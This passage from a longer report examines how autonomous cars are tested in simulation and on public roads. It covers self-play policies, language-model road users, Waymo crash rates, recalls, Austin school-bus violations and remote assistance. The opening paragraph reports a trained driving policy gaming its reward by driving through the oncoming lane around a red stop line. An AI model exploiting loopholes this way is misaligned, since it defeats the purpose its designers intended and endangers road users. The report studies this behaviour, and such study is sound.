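The policy also sometimes avoided the penalty for running a red light by driving through the oncoming lane. The simulator penalized driving over a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy could drive around it. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected. Most of the rest came from a difference between their definition of a violation and CARLA's. Nobody had foreseen or recorded the policy's way of driving around the line, but a person would recognize at once that it defeats the purpose of the light. Gigaflow's policy, which was about ten times the size of the Tartu networks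 and had far more training, ran very few red lights, so more training might remove some of these faults.

A little human data can also help. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a small network to copy 30 minutes of human driving. They then trained a second network by self-play, with a penalty for choosing actions very differently from the first:

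total loss = self-play loss + λ × difference from the human-trained network,

where λ sets how much the difference counts. The only other rewards were for reaching the destination and for avoiding collisions and the road edge. The researchers tested the policies in 10,000 recorded scenes in which the other road users repeated their recorded movements.

| Training | Collisions that were the policy's fault | Left the road |
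|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Imitation of 52 days of human driving, with further training in simulation | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The human data made the policy drive less hurriedly, keep more distance and yield more at junctions. It also seems to have made the policy leave the road slightly more often. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that these results may not carry over to real roads, because replayed people cannot respond to the policy.

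The human data probably helped by giving the policy a general preference for human habits, which self-play then extended to many other situations. Half an hour of driving contains too few unusual events for examples of them to have been the main benefit. The result is some evidence that a policy can apply human conventions in situations its recordings don't cover.

A policy may not need to practise against copies of itself either. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with training one car at a time among other simulated traffic and found no consistent advantage for self-play. Unlike copying, practice lets the policy experience the results of its own actions, including its mistakes. In an example from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a network trained by self-play slowed down and steered back from the edge of the road, while the same type of network trained by copying drifted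 off it.

The volunteer is a further problem because nobody in these simulated worlds holds up a sign, and a policy would learn to obey one only if obeying earned more reward. Engineers could add people who can see around a corner and signal when a car is coming. Drivers who obeyed them would crash less, so the policy might learn to trust anyone who signalled usefully, with or without a vest. That would be close to the right judgement without anyone having written it as a rule, but engineers would first have had to think of including people who direct traffic.

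### Language models as road users

A language model has probably learned about bystanders who direct cars around a crash, since its training text likely includes accounts of them. Engineers who use such a model to control a simulated driver therefore add knowledge that they neither wrote nor collected on the road.

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added road users of this kind to recorded nuPlan scenes. Each one receives a written role, such as a pedestrian running to catch a bus. Every two seconds, the language model also receives a description and a picture of the surroundings, and the result of its last action. It then chooses a direction and speed, or an action such as picking something up or getting into a car, and separate software turns the choice into realistic movement. The model can react to events that its role does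 not mention, such as the tested car sounding its horn.

The details are therefore unscripted, but people still chose the kinds of scene. Annotators listed about 80 rare situations from their own driving experience. They dropped those that were hard to simulate, such as snow-covered roads and potholes, and kept just over 50. They then rewrote the roles until each simulated person behaved as intended. In a check of ten kinds of scene, the simulated people did what their roles required in 89% of runs. The check did not test whether real people would have acted the same way.

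*General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov, 2026) compares language models with people on a much simpler task. In an earlier experiment, pairs of people had driven towards a point where two lanes merged, each controlling only the speed of their own car. Neither had right of way, and they could not talk to each other. The researchers gave the same task to two language models released in 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a separate copy of the same model driving each car.

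| | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters ending in a collision | 2.8% | 0% | 25.5% |
| Average gap between the cars at the merge | 3.9 m | 9.3 m | 3.8 m |
| Encounters where both drivers clearly changed speed | 53% | 95% | 43% |
| Effect of being on course to arrive first | More likely to go first | More likely to go first | More likely to go first |
| Effect of a higher speed, with the same expected lead | Less likely to go first | No clear effect | More likely to go first |

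In the last row, a faster car must start further back to be on course to arrive with the same lead, and people in that position were more inclined to let the other car go first. Neither language model reproduced this.

Gemini's average gap was almost exactly the same as the human average, but it crashed about nine times as often, so an average can look human even when the driving is much more dangerous. The results also depended on the prompt. Leaving out the model's previous plan raised o3's matches from four to all five of the human patterns tested, but lowered Gemini's from four to two. Newer models may do better, but because the prompt can change the results this much, each model and prompt would need its own comparison with people.

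A language model that waited for the volunteer would refute the strong reading if "its data" means recordings of driving. If "its data" means everything in the training text, it is hard to tell, because the text may include a story about almost exactly this scene, and few people outside the company that trained the model could check.

### Generated worlds

Simulators can also use generative models to create the appearance of a scene. *TeraSim-World* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) starts from any location on Earth. It downloads the road map, estimates how busy each road is from live traffic speeds, and uses a vision-language model to describe street photographs of the place. It then simulates the road users' movements. A video model called Cosmos-Drive uses the description, the map and the movements to produce matching footage from six cameras.

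This can show a car's cameras a street that no test car has recorded. But as in other simulators, the behaviour of the people in it comes from written rules or from networks, such as SMART, that learned from recordings. Engineers also script dangerous behaviour, such as running a red light, as they do in TeraSim.

The software works out where everyone will go before it makes the video, so if an engineer adds a flood only to the description of the scene, the simulated drivers will cross it as if the road were dry. The test could still show whether a car's cameras and software detect deep water, but not what the car would do if the driver ahead stopped, rolled down a window and waved it back, unless somebody had also modelled that driver's behaviour.

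### A person in the simulator

A simulator can also let a person control one of the vehicles. If that person has never seen a volunteer with a stop sign and waits for the volunteer to turn it, the simulation contains a judgement that nobody programmed or trained into it. The claim about simulated drivers still holds, because the judgement is the person's and the software only displays the scene. Once researchers record the response, though, they can replay it or train a network on it.

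Such a recording is useful only if people behave in the simulator much as they would on the road. Researchers say a simulator has absolute validity for a behaviour if measurements in the simulator match those on the road, for instance if people brake equally hard in both. It has relative validity if only the direction of an effect matches, for instance if people leave larger gaps in fog in both settings. A simulator can be valid for one behaviour and not for another.

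People probably behave differently in a simulator than on the road, because a collision can't hurt anyone and those who know they are in an experiment may be waiting for something to happen. In the merging experiment, participants also viewed the track from above and did not steer. Mohammad and colleagues note that a driver model developed from this data later generalized well to realistic merging, which suggests that some of the participants' behavior carries over. But merging is common, so researchers had realistic data to check the model against.

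How people interpret a hand-held sign may transfer fairly well from the simulator to the road, since it depends mostly on knowledge they already have. Their response to ice may transfer less well, because on a real road they would feel the tyres slip.

### The problem of checking

To show that a simulated person responds realistically to an unfamiliar scene, developers need records of real people in that scene, which are scarce because the scene is rare. Developers who find some will be tempted to train the model on them, but its response to that scene would then no longer be evidence of how it handles unfamiliar ones.

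A realistic simulator should also reproduce human mistakes. If one driver in five would set off too early in front of the volunteer, simulated drivers should do so about as often. A single recording can't show how common the mistake is, and a small experiment measures it poorly. Suppose 16 of 20 people wait for the volunteer. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%, so the experiment couldn't rule out a simulator whose drivers wait only 60% of the time. If 80 of 100 people wait, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. Researchers would have to test about 300 people to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a reaction that only one person in a hundred would have, such as swerving into the oncoming lane. They can't make up the numbers by retesting the same people, because the scene surprises each person only once.

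Language models add a difficulty because their answers tend to look plausible even when they are inaccurate. *An Agentic Approach for Active Data Collection, Travel Behavior Modeling* (2026) cites research in which language models' survey answers differed from people's in ways that were hard to detect. *GTA* (2026) says that early work on simulated characters controlled by language models gave limited evidence that the characters reproduce measured human behaviour. This matters for projects such as *LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests* (2025), which uses language models to simulate aggressive, drunk or distracted drivers. A model trained on a great deal of text about drunk driving may still get the timing of a drunk driver's braking wrong.

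An experiment could help answer this question. Researchers could choose a kind of scene, remove everything like it from the training data, and have the developers submit the simulated drivers' responses in advance. They could then put several hundred people through the scene once each in a driving simulator and compare the full range of their responses, not just the average, with the simulated ones. A smaller group could face a harmless version on a test track, to check that the driving simulator had not changed people's behaviour. For a language model, the researchers would have to invent a new scene, because the training text is hard to search.

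Car fleets could provide another check by recording how nearby human drivers respond to rare events, as long as developers kept some kinds of event out of training. Success on one kind of event would not guarantee success on another, but correctly predicting people's responses to many kinds left out of training would be good evidence that a simulator's drivers generalize somewhat as people do.

### What a pass in simulation supports

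Suppose a car completes 10,000 simulated drives without a failure. If those drives are a random sample of what the simulator can produce, the car's failure rate in simulation is probably below 0.03%. Now suppose that one real drive in 1,000 includes a kind of scene the simulator never produces, such as a volunteer directing traffic, and that the car fails in half of those drives. It will then fail in at least 0.05% of real drives. Completing a million simulated drives without a failure would lower the limit on the simulated failure rate to 0.0003%, but the car would still fail in at least 0.05% of real drives.

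The danger is greatest when the same people design the car, the scenes and the simulated road users. Engineers who never thought of a volunteer will have no rule for one in the car, no test that includes one, and no simulated drivers that can react to one. The car then passes its tests partly because they have the same gaps as its design. Scenes from outside the team can help, such as those based on crash reports, other companies' incidents and the experience of people like Gu's annotators. The best of the eight planners that Gu and colleagues tested in collision-prone scenes scored only about 0.65 out of 1. Some of the difficulty may be artificial, because the pedestrians followed precomputed paths and could not step out of the way.

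A car may also pass a test because it is given information it would not have on the road. In Gu's scenes with traffic police, the tested car receives a written description of what each person is visibly doing, such as "waving to stop a car". A planner that stops is responding to that description, while a real car would first have to recognize the gesture.

### Searching for failures automatically

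Engineers don't have to choose every test themselves. Software can search for scenes in which the car drives badly, which means looking for

ξ\* = the scene ξ in Ξ with the largest loss L(ξ),

where Ξ is the set of scenes the simulator can build and L(ξ) measures how badly the car drives in scene ξ. The search can combine a speed, an angle and a parked lorry in a way that no engineer would have thought to try. It may therefore find failures that nobody foresaw, even though people defined all the ingredients.

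Do, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SPHINX*, point out that many searches of this kind cannot go beyond the ranges engineers set by hand, and that two crashes can have the same loss but different causes. For example, the policy may have recognized a vehicle too late in one and steered unsteadily in the other. A search that uses only the loss can keep finding versions of one fault, or exploit a quirk of the simulator.

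Their system starts from the policy's failures. For each moment of a drive, it estimates which parts of the image influenced the decision, how many of them were irrelevant to driving, how uncertain the policy was, and how much its steering and braking fluctuated. A vision-language model uses this to suggest what went wrong. A language model then designs new scenes that target the weakness, and the researchers retrain the policy on them. For example, if the policy detected a stationary bus but failed to brake, the new scenes would include more obstacles like it. Do and colleagues report that this retraining made policies consistently more robust than existing methods of generating scenes did.

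Even this search depends on how people define bad driving. Suppose the simulator did include the volunteer, and the car set off before the sign turned but hit nobody. If the loss counted only collisions, lane departures and harsh braking, the search would not flag this as a failure. The measure of irrelevant image regions has a similar weakness, because people decide what is relevant. If their list covers lanes and vehicles but not the bottom of a pole, a policy that correctly relied on the loose pole would appear to be using an irrelevant part of the image.

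Engineers usually learn more from a failure the search finds than from a pass, because they can watch the scene, judge whether the simulated people behaved believably, and repeat it with real cars on a test track. When the search finds nothing, they cannot tell whether the car is safe or the simulator lacks the scenes and people that would make it fail.

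## What the road record shows about people and robotaxis

Public roads present situations that nobody thought to include in a simulated test. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles on American roads with nobody in the driver's seat, which is enough to compare them with human drivers on ordinary crashes. It is harder to compare how they handle situations like the volunteer with the stop sign, because most of those end without a crash.

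### Crash rates

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the five areas where it has driven most: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports that its cars had about three crashes in which someone was seriously injured or killed, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that people would have had driving the same distance. Because three crashes is a small sample, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if chance is the only source of error.

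The figure for human drivers comes from police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since people crash more often in dense areas. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day. It also does not adjust for serious crashes that were never reported to the police, which makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

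Waymo did this counting itself, but it works mainly from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, and publishes the data for others to check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made a separate count. In its study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports on 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported about 22% of them to the police.

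| | Waymo's count | IIHS count |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Miles without a human driver | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes included | Serious injury or death | Any that a reasonable person would report |
| Waymo's crashes | About 3 | 64 |
| Waymo's rate per million miles | 0.01 | 1.28 |
| Human rate per million miles | 0.21 | 4.06 |
| Reduction | 95% | 68% |

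The two reductions differ mainly because they cover different crashes. For crashes that caused any injury, Waymo reports a reduction of 82% and Teoh and colleagues found 81%. This close agreement is reassuring because the two teams used different methods. However, part of the reduction is due to nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes having nobody inside to injure.

The IIHS count isn't fully independent either, because the researchers relied on Waymo for its mileage and for the descriptions of its crashes. Other companies don't publish their driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate the same rate for them. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 3% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on two crashes.

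### Which conflicts the rates measure

Waymo also breaks down injury crashes by type. The middle column of the table below shows how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
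| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

Nearly half of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided would have been between vehicles at intersections. These crashes mostly arise in familiar situations. Drivers who run a red light or hit the car in front are usually drunk, tired, going too fast or looking elsewhere. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, similarly contrasts driverless cars with people "who can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention" in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

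Even alert people can do badly in a sudden emergency. Their reactions vary widely, as Li and colleagues noted, and a driver with only a second or two to react can't use much of what they know about the world. Automation appears to help a great deal in these situations, based on the IIHS data. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, although Waymo's cars did so only twice. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

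Fast reactions do not prevent every crash. In January 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica braked but still struck a nine-year-old near a school, causing minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating. A single collision can't show whether an attentive human driver would have avoided it.

Both comparisons measure Waymo against actual human driving, including by drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that this differs from asking how well a person could drive. Waymo uses a reference driver model to study that in simulation, but it cannot calculate a matching crash rate for real roads because nobody knows how many miles people drive while fully attentive.

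The rates also leave out incidents without contact. Waymo counts a crash only if its own car touched something, to match how police records treat human drivers. If a Waymo drives past a school bus while children are boarding and hits nobody, the trip lowers Waymo's crash rate by adding miles without a crash. A low crash rate is therefore strong evidence that a car handles common conflicts well, but weak evidence that it interprets unusual scenes correctly.

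### Emergency scenes and the argument over "edge case"

In July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about how their vehicles behaved around police, firefighters and paramedics. According to NHTSA (2026), cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", meaning the system lacks an ability it needs even when no part is broken. He added that "emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'"

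There had been an example in Austin four months earlier. On March 1, after a gunman killed three people and injured 15 in the city's nightlife district, a Waymo blocked the street as an ambulance tried to get through. The car did not move, and the ambulance had to take another route. A police officer then drove the car into a parking garage, less than two minutes after reaching it. Local officials told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the delay had not significantly affected the emergency response. Waymo replied that safety was at the core of its work and that it was committed to "continuous learning".

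Morrison and Koopman seem to disagree about whether such a scene is an edge case, but only because they use the term differently. Morrison means something rare or extreme, while in Koopman's sense even a fire engine with its lights flashing could be an edge case for a particular car.

Koopman argues that a rare event still needs a safe response if it could cause severe harm, and that an event that happens to hurt nobody can still reveal a safety problem. He describes online arguments in which supporters of robotaxis call an incident rare and other people reply that the same thing has happened to them.

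Both sides of those arguments can be right, because a fleet meets rare events far more often than any one driver does. Suppose a kind of scene comes up once in a million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for fifty years has a slightly less than even chance of meeting it. Waymo's fleet would have met it about 271 times by June 2026. A company can therefore expect to see many events that most drivers would call once-in-a-lifetime, and has more reason to prepare for them.

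NHTSA asked the companies to put their resources into the problem immediately and planned to meet them by the end of July to hear their solutions. In its announcement of the letter, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the agency also promised to keep using its enforcement powers against developers that fail to deal with serious safety concerns.

### Flooded lanes and closed freeways

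Waymo has also recalled its software over hazards that do not involve emergency crews. In such recalls, the company usually updates the software rather than having owners return their cars. In the school-bus recall, for example, it updated 3,067 vehicles.

Waymo's May 2026 recall over flooded roads covered both its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. A driver should stop before reaching deep water, because entering it can cause a loss of control. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, its cars might slow but not stop on faster roads after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable.

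So the software could detect a possible danger and still choose the wrong response. A rule to stop when unsure is meant to cover cases like this. A car that stops on a fast road risks being hit from behind, which may be why the software treated these roads differently. But slowing down helps only if the car then stays out of the water.

People drive into floodwater too. Although the recall shows that the company had a fault to correct, it doesn't show that Waymo's cars entered deep water more often than people did.

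A month later, Waymo recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles because it could let them enter and drive in freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). In these zones, a driver has to recognise that temporary cones, barriers and signs have changed which lanes are open, even though the permanent road markings have not changed. Some policies tested in Fail2Drive had trouble with a similar task.

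The human figures in both crash comparisons exclude freeways, so they are little help in judging how Waymo's cars perform there. Waymo's driverless cars also did not use freeways during the period Teoh and colleagues studied. When a company takes its cars onto a new type of road, they may face situations that its earlier record does not cover.

### School buses in Austin

The best-documented robotaxi failures involve stopped school buses. In Texas, drivers must stop and wait when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On an undivided road, this applies to traffic in both directions. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transportation for the Austin school district, said that Waymo's cars treated the bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all.

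A car that treats a bus like an ordinary stop sign makes the same kind of mistake as one that sets off too early in front of the road worker. In both scenes, the resemblance to an ordinary stop sign correctly leads the car to stop, but it also leads the car to set off again without waiting for the signal it needs.

The case unfolded over most of a school year:

- **August 20, 2025.** Waymo released the version of its driverless software in which, according to its later recall filing, the fault began.
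- **September 22.** A Waymo slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm.
- **October 17.** NHTSA opened an investigation, which it recorded in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after media reports of a similar incident.
- **November 5.** Waymo told the Austin district that it had updated its software to resolve the issue.
- **November 20.** The district's lawyer replied that five more violations had followed and demanded that Waymo stop driving during school-run hours. Waymo refused.
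- **Early December.** The district lent Waymo buses and a parking lot for a test session.
- **December 10.** Waymo notified NHTSA of the recall.
- **December 11 to January 12, 2026.** The district recorded at least four more violations, on dates listed in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

By the middle of January the district had counted 24 violations. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB later began looking into another from March 25. No child had been hit in any of the violations the district had reported by early March. But according to Government Technology, the district's lawyer described one in which a Waymo drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

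The December session was meant to give Waymo the examples its cars seemed to lack. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Hafezizadeh said that Waymo brought two cars, the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers, and his staff did whatever Waymo asked for four hours. "After that, they had another two or three violations," he said. Wired reported on the district's efforts in March 2026 and wrote in its headline that they hadn't worked.

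Outsiders do not know enough to be sure that retraining failed, though this is often taken to show that it did. School Transportation News describes the session as a test of the software, while The Texas Tribune says that Waymo collected data, apparently to improve its cars. Neither account establishes whether that data reached the network before the next violation. Four hours in a parking lot would also include little of what happens around a bus on a real street, such as other drivers passing it. The session is good evidence that a quick, staged set of examples did not solve the problem in the following weeks, but not that more data could never solve it.

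The case would fit Koopman's speculation that end-to-end systems are harder to correct. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he adds that he would expect such a system to have difficulty with something like a stop sign on a bus, which has its own unusual rule. He doesn't claim to know that this is the cause, and says he does not want to get ahead of the NTSB's investigation.

In the recall filing, NHTSA lists the affected software as beginning with the August 20 release, which suggests that an update introduced the fault or made it worse. If so, the earlier software may have handled buses better, and too little training of Waymo's cars on buses would not fully explain the problem. Koopman had already raised this possibility, noting that if the behaviour was new in the autumn of 2025, the many safe miles before then were driven by different software and did not predict how the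 new version would behave around buses.

Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, told The Texas Tribune that "the Waymos were not learning." About 98% of the human drivers ticketed for passing a school bus in the first semester did not get a second ticket, he said, while Waymo kept getting tickets.

Comparing one person's tickets with a whole fleet's is not quite fair, because the fleet passes many more buses. Some of the 98% may also have passed another bus without being caught, or not met one. But Pickford has identified a real difference in how people and fleets improve. A person who pays a fine can decide to wait properly at the next bus. Waymo paid each ticket on time, yet its cars could not change until engineers had found a working correction and sent it out. That correction can reach every car, while each human driver has to learn separately.

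### Human judgement on request

Robotaxi companies use remote assistants to help their cars handle strange scenes. When the software's confidence is low, it can send a question to an assistant, who watches from a distance and answers it or suggests what to do. Koopman says these assistants supply the common sense that machine learning lacks. He regards the combination as a hybrid driver, part computer and part human, and thinks robotaxis are not currently viable without it except under very restricted conditions.

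The assistant normally advises the car rather than steering it. After the collision in Santa Monica, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. Companies may also limit what assistants can do, for instance by forbidding them to move a car remotely in some circumstances. Koopman objects to the suggestion that this makes their advice optional, like phoning a friend. If the car cannot tell whether a traffic light is red, its safety depends on the assistant's answer.

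He lists four conditions for remote assistance to work:

1. The car has to recognise when it needs help. Networks tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar scenes, so the car may never ask.
2. The assistant has to understand the scene, including what happened before the call. A live picture may not show that the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, or that something is under its tyres.
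3. The assistant needs enough time and control to solve the problem. Working out what is going on may take tens of seconds, during which traffic keeps moving.
4. The company has to keep the assistants' own mistakes rare through training, qualification and monitoring, because the car usually has no way to correct them.

A 2023 crash shows how much can depend on the second condition. Another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which then dragged her. Moving a car out of the way after a collision is often sensible, but not when someone is underneath it, so the software or person making that decision has to know whether anyone is there.

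The fourth condition failed in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account that may change, describes the incident. At about 7:55 on the morning of January 12, a bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Novi the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus.

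The software had correctly stopped for the bus and asked for help. The human assistant made the wrong judgement, despite presumably knowing what a school bus was. The NTSB has not yet determined why. The assistant may have had a poor view, misread the picture or hurried, and each would call for a different remedy.

Waymo could rely less on a single answer from the assistant by having the car keep waiting while its own sensors still detect flashing lights. But asking the assistant would be of little use if the car rejected every answer that conflicted with its sensors. Engineers have to decide which advice the car should accept and which needs a second check, and that rule will also have exceptions.

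Staffing is also difficult because requests for help do not arrive evenly. As an invented example, suppose a company runs 3,000 cars, each of which asks for help once an hour for 30 seconds. On average, 25 assistants would be busy. If a power cut then put out the traffic lights across a city, and each car asked for a minute of help every five minutes, the company would need 600. Koopman warns about this kind of surge. Cars that cannot get an answer would probably wait where they are, blocking streets when the city most needs them clear.

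In a letter asking NHTSA to look into remote assistance, United States senator Markey (2026) reported that companies' policies, standards and qualifications for remote assistants also vary widely. Teoh and colleagues point out that the federal crash database doesn't distinguish people who advise a car from people who drive it remotely.

### The missing comparison

Five vehicles besides the Waymo passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, presumably all driven by people. Three passenger vehicles overtook it in the next lane, another passed it in the opposite direction while the Waymo was waiting for advice, and one more followed the Waymo when it moved off. At least four drivers had made the same mistake before the Waymo did, so it would be misleading to conclude from the footage of the Waymo alone that a person would have coped.

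This is about as close as the public record comes to showing people and a robotaxi in the same odd scene, but it doesn't show how often either would pass the bus. The NTSB counted the vehicles that passed but not those that stopped and waited, and it chose to investigate this bus because a Waymo had passed it.

The district's tickets cover many more buses. The district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August by around the time its cameras had caught Waymo's cars 19 times, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Waymo accounted for about 0.3% of them. If Waymos made up more than 0.3% of the traffic around stopped buses, they broke the law less often than people did, but if they made up one vehicle in 3,500, they broke it about ten times as often.

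Without that figure, Waymo and Koopman have reached opposite conclusions. Waymo said it believed its November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman roughly calculated that the cars' record was much worse than human drivers', perhaps by a factor of ten. Footage from the cameras on the buses could help settle the question if someone used it to count every vehicle that met a stopped bus, including those that waited.

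For other situations, there are even fewer records of human driving to compare with robotaxis. By March 2026, Austin had logged 230 problems with self-driving cars, including collisions, blocked traffic and ignored police signals, but its list leaves out human drivers. People also block ambulances and drive into emergency scenes, which is why the law provides for fines and jail. A driver who does this and then moves on will seldom appear in a federal letter or a viral video, but a branded robotaxi often will.

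The record may also leave out robotaxi mistakes that nobody recorded. Koopman notes that most of the school-bus reports came from Austin because its buses had cameras, while those from Atlanta depended on somebody seeing the car. No published study appears to have compared people and robotaxis in the same kinds of unusual scene, counting both successes and failures. Without such a study, a list of robotaxi incidents can show what mistakes the cars make, but not whether people make them less often.
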